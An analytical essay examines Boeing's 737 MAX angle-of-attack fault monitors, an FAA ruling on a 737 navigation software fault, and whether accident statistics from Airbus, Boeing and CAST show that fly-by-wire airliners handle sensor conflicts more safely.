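Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 flights for AoA sensor failures and concluded that the monitors would have caught every one they found. The next table compares some known failures with the three monitors Boeing has described publicly.

| Vane failure | Relevant check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 21° too high throughout the flight, as on Lion Air 610 | The angle should settle near zero once the aircraft is fast enough | Caught |
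| Jumps to 74.5° and loses its heating current, as on Ethiopian 302 | A very high angle with no heating current suggests a collision | Caught |
| Jams on the ground | The vane should swing upwards at take-off | Caught |
| Freezes at about 4° during the climb, as on the Lufthansa A321 | None of the three clearly applies | Uncertain |

One of the other two monitors may cover a vane that freezes in flight. The failure in the last row happened on Airbus aircraft, so it doesn't contradict Boeing's claim about the 737. But it is a realistic way for a vane to fail, and 737 records may contain few examples of it.

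The strength of the claim depends on how many failures the engineers found, and Boeing has not given a number. If the monitors caught all of $n$ independent failures, the highest miss rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the monitors caught all of 30 past failures, they could still miss about one in ten future ones. If they caught all of 300, they could miss about one in 100. These figures assume that future failures will resemble the old ones and that Boeing did not design the monitors around the same records. If it did, a perfect score is weaker evidence, and a better test would use failures that the designers had not seen.

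Boeing has not said how it found the failures. If it searched for flights on which the left and right vanes disagreed, it would have missed any on which both froze at the same angle. Boeing also has not said how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane, though the several million normal flights could provide a good estimate. If the monitors flagged healthy vanes as often as vanes really failed, half of all "AOA FAIL" messages would be wrong.

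Boeing's claim is still good evidence that the system would have recognised the faults behind both MAX accidents, but it does not support the conclusion that the monitors would catch every AoA fault. Boeing does not assume that they would, since it presents the switch as a backup in case they miss one.

### Is this a third sensor?

Aviation Week described the system as a third source of angle-of-attack data, and the term in American law is "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system". A third vane, or an angle calculated from lift or inertial measurements, would give the software another reading throughout the flight. The software could then reject a faulty vane's reading when it disagreed with the other two, even if the vane had failed in a way not seen before.

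According to Boeing, its monitors check whether a vane has behaved plausibly. They do not measure the angle themselves, and a default value only protects calculations that can use a fixed number. The system is therefore better described as a set of fault detectors than as a third sensor. The aircraft still has two vanes, so after it rejects one, it has only one measured angle left.

The monitors are better than an extra vane in one respect. They test each vane separately, so they could reject two that had failed in the same way, whereas a vote among three would accept the faulty pair's reading. They also show the crew which side is faulty, which the old AOA DISAGREE message did not. EASA's compromise therefore deals with much of the danger, although three independent sources would protect better against unfamiliar faults.

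The improvement also applies only to the AoA vanes. If a pitot probe ices up on a MAX 10, the monitors will not replace the false airspeed, and the pilots will still have to work out which display is right.

### A software fault the FAA accepted

Just before the MAX 10's approval, the FAA had to judge another assumption about pilots. Two updates to the 737's navigation software, U14 and U14.1, contained a fault. If a crew abandoned a landing and the pilot then changed the programmed route, the autopilot could switch from the mode that follows the planned climb or descent to a simpler way of controlling pitch.

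An FAA review board decided on 2 October 2026 that this was not a safety concern. Its reasons, quoted in *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard* (Johnsson, 2026), were that "pilots retain full control of the aircraft" and that the indications are "clear and unambiguous". Boeing was to tell airlines how to recognise and respond to the problem, and the FAA was to send its own bulletin to airlines and foreign regulators. New Vision's *US regulator finds Boeing 737 MAX software bug 'not a safety concern'* (2026) reported that Boeing was also preparing a procedure for restoring the automatic guidance.

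Boeing had argued similarly that pilots would notice a problem with MCAS and could overcome it with the normal controls. The argument is stronger here because the navigation fault removes some guidance but doesn't repeatedly move the tailplane against the pilots. As described, it also doesn't create false speeds or a false stall warning. The crew has to notice one change in the automation, while a MAX crew in 2018 had to find the urgent problem among several alarms.

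Even so, an abandoned landing is a poor time for such a change, because the aircraft is close to the ground and the pilots are adding thrust, retracting the flaps and landing gear and talking to controllers. Southwest and United asked Boeing to pause deliveries of 737s with the software, according to *Boeing works to correct 737 flight guidance software flaw* (Corry, 2026). *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reported that this was one of many faults that had led US airlines to avoid the updates. The Daily Chronicle (2026) reported in *Boeing’s 737 MAX software issue not a safety risk, but concerns linger* that, after the FAA's decision, some people in the industry were still worried about the demands on pilots.

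The FAA's decision is reasonable given the limited effect of the fault, but its statement cites no test of how quickly airline pilots notice the change. Researchers could test this in a simulator by having airline crews fly an ordinary abandoned landing with a late change of route and no warning about the software. They would measure how long the crews took to notice and how far the aircraft strayed from its intended path.

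## Do accident statistics show that integrated aircraft are safer?

Fly-by-wire airliners have fewer fatal accidents per flight than older designs, and the difference is probably not due to chance. But the published statistics group aircraft by whether software limits the pilot's commands, not by whether the pilot or the aircraft resolves conflicting sensor readings. The A320 and the 737 of the same era, which are used for similar flights, have almost the same fatal accident record.

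### Airbus's comparison

Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, published in February 2026, sorts jets into four generations. The fourth consists of fly-by-wire aircraft with envelope protection, including the A320 and every later Airbus, the Boeing 777 and 787, and Embraer's E-Jets. The third consists of aircraft with electronic displays and mostly conventional controls, including the 757, the 767 and all but the earliest 737s, up to and including the 737 MAX.

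| Accidents per million flights, ten years to 2025 | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Fatal, leaving out those that killed only people on the ground | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond economic repair | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Fatal loss of control in flight | 0.06 | 0 |

Loss of control in flight (LOC-I) covers accidents in which an aircraft departs from controlled flight and a system failure is not the primary cause. Over the whole life of each generation, the fatal LOC-I rate is 91% lower for fourth-generation aircraft than for third-generation aircraft. Airbus credits envelope protection for this, but it has a commercial interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

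Grouping aircraft by generation doesn't separate integrated designs from those that rely on the crew. The fourth generation includes both the 777 and the A320, but only the 777 gives both pilots the same selected airspeed. The third generation includes the highly automated MD-11. Differences in accident statistics between generations therefore reflect everything that changed from one to the next, of which the handling of sensor conflicts is only a small part.

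### Taking out the MAX

Both 737 MAX accidents happened within the ten years and are counted in the older group, the third-generation jets. Airbus doesn't give the number of accidents behind its rates, but it can be estimated from the company's traffic figures. Third-generation jets made about 15.7 million flights in 2015 and 14.3 million in 2025, with a dip during the pandemic, so perhaps 135 million over the decade. At 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, that is about 19 accidents. Without the two MAX accidents there would be about 17, and the rate would be about 0.13, still about three times that of the newer group.

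Fourth-generation jets made perhaps 165 million flights in the same period, which implies about seven fatal accidents. With counts of $a$ and $b$, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio $R$ between two accident rates comes from

$$\ln R\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac1a+\frac1b}$$

For 17 and seven accidents, the ratio is 3.0, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.2. The newer group is therefore probably safer even when the MAX accidents are excluded, but its advantage could be anywhere from slight to very large.

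Airbus and Boeing both left Air India Flight 171 out of the newer group because investigators had not classified the cause by the time the figures were published. The aircraft, a 787, crashed after losing engine thrust in June 2025, killing 260 people. Including it would raise the newer group's rate from 0.02 to about 0.026 on the measure that excludes deaths on the ground.

### What counts as loss of control

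If a false sensor reading brings down an aircraft, analysts may classify the accident as a system failure, which leaves it out of the LOC-I figures. This choice can be arbitrary, as the two MAX accidents show. MCAS acted on a false angle of attack in both. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts fatal accidents by region and industry-assigned category. It lists one fatal accident in eastern and southern Africa in ten years, a system failure with 157 deaths, which must be Ethiopian 302. It lists no fatal system-failure accidents in Asia and the Pacific, where the only category that fits Lion Air 610 is LOC-I.

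Boeing reports six fatal LOC-I accidents worldwide from 2016 to 2025. It doesn't name them, but the regions and death tolls it gives suggest they were the following flights.

| Flight | Aircraft | Generation | Deaths on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| flydubai 981 (2016) | 737-800 | Third | 62 |
| Emirates 521 (2016) | 777 | Fourth | 0 (a firefighter died) |
| Cubana 972 (2018) | 737-200 | Second | 112 |
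| Lion Air 610 (2018) | 737 MAX | Third | 189 |
| Atlas Air 3591 (2019) | 767 freighter | Third | 3 |
| Sriwijaya Air 182 (2021) | 737-500 | Third | 62 |

The deaths add up to Boeing's total of 428. Airbus reports no fatal LOC-I accidents for fourth-generation aircraft in this decade, so it must have put the Emirates accident in another category or not counted it as fatal.

That one decision matters a great deal. Airbus's rate of 0.06 implies about eight LOC-I accidents in the older group, or six without the MAX, against none in the newer group. If the groups were equally safe, each accident would have about a 45% chance of involving an older jet, because older jets made about 45% of the flights. All six would do so only 0.8% of the time:

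$$0.45^6\approx0.008$$

With Boeing's list, removing Lion Air 610 leaves three accidents in the older group and one in the newer. Equally safe groups would produce a result at least that lopsided about a quarter of the time:

$$4(0.45)^3(0.55)+0.45^4\approx0.24$$

Airbus's statistics also include some smaller jets that Boeing's leave out, which may explain part of the gap between eight accidents and four. Either way, the strength of the evidence from the last ten years depends on how people classified a handful of crashes.

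Air France 447 is a similar borderline case because it began with iced probes and ended with a stall. Mumaw, Haworth and Feary (2019), in *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents*, treated it as loss of control. The accident happened too long ago to affect the fourth generation's ten-year rate of zero, but it would count in the lifetime rate if Airbus also classified it as loss of control.

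Airbus's fatal accident rates leave out three of the clearest cases in which an integrated system apparently acted on bad data. One is the XL Airways A320, whose computers rejected a working vane because two frozen ones agreed. It is missing from all of Airbus's figures because it was on a check flight, and Airbus counts only flights that carry paying passengers, cargo or mail. Boeing includes check flights. The other two cases are the pitch-downs on Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230, which killed nobody and so don't affect any fatal accident rate.

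### Different decades, different airlines

The 91% figure covers more accidents, so chance is less likely to explain it. Its weakness is that the two generations did much of their flying at different times. More than half of the fourth generation's 293 million flights were in the last ten years, while the third generation has been flying since 1980. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate for all jets fell by 60% between the decade ending in 2015 and the one ending in 2025.

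Suppose two aircraft types are equally safe at any given time, and the accident rate for both falls from 1.0 in one decade to 0.4 in the next. If one type makes 80% of its flights in the first decade and the other makes 80% in the second, their average rates over the two decades will be 0.88 and 0.52, and the second type will look 41% safer.

Regional differences can mislead in the same way. These are Boeing's figures for jets destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair from 2016 to 2025, by the airline's home region.

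| Region | Hull losses | Rate per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 18 | 0.19 |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 17 | 0.19 |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 19 | 0.26 |
| Middle East | 5 | 0.38 |
| South America | 12 | 0.83 |
| Eastern and southern Africa | 4 | 1.48 |
| Western and central Africa | 6 | 11.63 |

The highest rate is about 60 times the lowest, a far bigger difference than the one between generations. If a type makes 10% of its flights for airlines in eastern and southern Africa and the rest in North America, its rate will be almost 50% higher than if it makes only 2% of them there. (Western and central Africa had no fatal jet accidents in the decade, despite its hull losses. Its airlines made only about half a million flights.)

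Aircraft generations also differ in age and in the type of work they do. All three fatal accidents that Airbus and Boeing count for 2025 involved third-generation aircraft. A regional jet collided with an army helicopter, a 32-year-old 747 freighter ran off a runway and hit a vehicle, and an engine came off a 34-year-old MD-11 freighter. Better handling of conflicting airspeeds would probably not have prevented any of them.

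Runway accidents give a rough idea of how much these background differences matter. The fatal rate for aircraft running off the runway is 60% lower in the fourth generation than in the third, according to Airbus. Envelope protection has little to do with staying on a runway, and only 18% of the fleet has Airbus's system for preventing overruns. If the whole 60% reflects newer aircraft, better airlines and safer decades, and if the same advantages apply to LOC-I, then the part of the LOC-I reduction left to explain is

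$$1-\frac{1-0.91}{1-0.60}\approx0.78$$

On those assumptions, the LOC-I rate of fourth-generation jets would still be 78% lower. This correction is crude, because loss of control may depend more on training than runway accidents do, and fly-by-wire may itself help pilots land at the right speed. But it suggests that something about these aircraft prevents loss of control, and envelope protection is the obvious candidate. This protection helps a crew distracted by bad weather at least as much as one with a blocked probe, and probably more, because it needs good sensor data.

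### The A320 and the 737

A fairer comparison uses aircraft that do the same job. The next table shows Boeing's lifetime figures, by type, for fatal accidents in which the aircraft was a total loss.

| Type | Accidents | Rate per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| 737-600 to 737-900 | 11 | 0.08 |
| A320 family, before the neo | 14 | 0.07 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |
| A320neo family | 1 | 0.04 |
| A350 | 1 | 0.46 |

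The first two rows give the most useful comparison because both types fly mainly short and medium routes for a wide range of airlines, and both have made well over 100 million flights. The 737 relies more on its crew to resolve sensor conflicts, yet the two fatal accident rates are nearly the same. But there have been so few accidents that the A320's true rate could be anywhere from less than half to about twice the 737's.

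The A320 also entered service about ten years before this generation of 737, when flying was more dangerous, so these figures probably understate the A320's safety. Even so, any advantage from its computers is too small to distinguish from the effects of other causes of fatal accidents.

The MAX's accident rate looks much worse than the neo's, but it is based on two accidents caused by the same system, which Boeing has since redesigned. The neo's only accident was a collision with a fire engine on a runway in Lima. The A350 handles bad air data better than almost any other aircraft, but it has the highest rate in the table because one hit another aircraft on a runway in Tokyo. That rate is not good evidence that the A350 is more dangerous than a 737.

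Jalopnik's *Boeing Vs. Airbus Safety* covers only the United States, which removes much of the effect of regional differences. After excluding maintenance-related cases, it finds 0.39 aircraft-related incidents per million departures for Boeing and 0.38 for Airbus. But it compares manufacturers, so it groups the 777 and 787 with the 737. The website Turbli analysed US accidents caused by malfunctioning systems and found only two to six a year in more than six million flights, none of them fatal. It warned that with so few accidents, a doubling from one year to the next may mean nothing. Neither analysis adjusts for differences between airlines, which would require comparing both kinds of aircraft within the same airline, with the same training and maintenance.

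### Crews who lost track of the aircraft

Investigators can count how often bad data played a part in a set of accidents, rather than comparing accident rates. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership between the US government and industry, did this for 18 accidents and serious incidents from 1998 to 2010. In each, the crew had lost awareness of the aircraft's attitude or of its energy, meaning its speed and height. Airbus, Boeing, Embraer, airlines, the pilots' union, NASA and the FAA all took part in the follow-up work, according to CAST's *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report* (2014).

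The team identified 12 recurring factors, and every event involved at least six of them. *Loss of Control Due to Flight Crew Loss of Airplane State Awareness* (Andjorin, 2015) lists invalid data from sensors or other sources as a factor in five of the 18 events, and ineffective alerting and distraction as factors in all 18. In 17 events the crew had no clear view of the horizon or ground, and in 14 they were confused about what the automation was doing.

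The count of five events is the more informative figure. It suggests that bad data contributes to a substantial minority of these accidents, but that most happen with the instruments working, so better handling of sensor faults could not have prevented them.

The figure of 18 out of 18 is weaker evidence than it appears to be. Feary, Mumaw and Billman, in *A Summary of Results from Technologies for Aircraft State Awareness Safety Enhancement*, counted alerts as "ineffective" if they never sounded, came too late or failed to get the crew's attention. They chose events in which crews had lost track of the aircraft, which almost by definition excluded flights where an alert had put the crew right in time.

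Mumaw and colleagues later examined 28 such events, including the original 18, and again found that alerting had failed in every one. Unreliable airspeed, which they defined to include other air data faults that corrupt it, was a hazard in five. Two of the five involved fly-by-wire Airbuses (Air France 447 and the XL Airways A320), and the others involved a 757, a 717 and an MD-83. These five events are the most direct evidence on sensor faults in any of these studies, but a three-to-two split cannot show which kind of design is safer.

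Fly-by-wire did not guarantee good alerting either. Of the 23 cases of missing or unnoticed alerts that the researchers classified by aircraft generation, six involved fourth-generation aircraft. That generation made just under half of all jet flights by 2015 and a smaller share in earlier years, so six out of 23 is not obviously low. The figure also can't be treated as a rate, because the researchers deliberately favoured larger and newer aircraft when choosing what to study.

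The recommendations of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) nevertheless support integrated designs. For new aircraft, Andjorin lists removing invalid airspeed from the displays, making data sources more tolerant of faults and linking each fault to its checklist. He says the latest designs from the four major manufacturers already have these features. CAST's *SE208* also recommends displays that show which data the autopilot, flight control laws and main instruments are using, after the team found that crews in 15 of the 18 events were unaware of the state of the aircraft's systems.

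The Commercial Aviation Safety Team used expert judgment to predict that its 11 proposals would cut the risk of such events in the US by about 80% by 2025. It expected most of the reduction to come from training and airline procedures, because airlines can retrain pilots much faster than replace aircraft. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that the airlines' trade body found no accidents anywhere in 2025 caused by loss of control in flight (LOC-I), but one good year doesn't show whether the training, the aircraft or luck was responsible.

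### The faults nobody counts

An accident rate can't show whether crews rarely face sensor conflicts or usually handle them well. An aircraft type with ten conflicts per million flights has 0.1 accidents per million if crews mishandle one conflict in 100. A type with one conflict per million flights has the same accident rate if crews mishandle one in ten. But the first type needs better software, and the second needs better-trained pilots.

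To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know about the conflicts that ended well, but few records show them. If an integrated aircraft rejects a bad probe, it may store a maintenance message and fly on without the pilots noticing. If a 737 crew compares three airspeeds and picks the right two, they write a line in the log and an engineer cleans the probe. Neither flight causes damage or injury, so neither counts as an accident. Outsiders know about the Transavia crews' diagnosis, and the 13 flights that survived iced probes before and around the time of Air France 447, only because BEA investigated them.

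The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which advised the FAA in 2013, concluded that pilots often manage equipment faults successfully and that the aviation system is designed to rely on them to do so, but it found very few sources of data about these successes. Studies based on accidents therefore tend to make pilots look worse than they are, but they also leave out every fault that software resolved before a pilot had to act.

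Voluntary reports can't supply the missing data. Observers riding in the cockpit record good outcomes as well as bad ones, and the working group had their records from 9,155 ordinary flights. But if a serious sensor conflict happens once in 100,000 flights, there was only about a 9% chance that those records would include one.

Flight recorders could provide the missing numbers because they store readings from every flight, including uneventful ones. CAST has searched US flight data for situations like those in its study and found some, but Mumaw and colleagues say it has not published specific numbers. An airline that flies both 737s and A320s could search both fleets' records, much as Boeing did for faulty 737 vanes, to count the disagreements and check how far each aircraft strayed from its path before the pilots or the aircraft resolved them.
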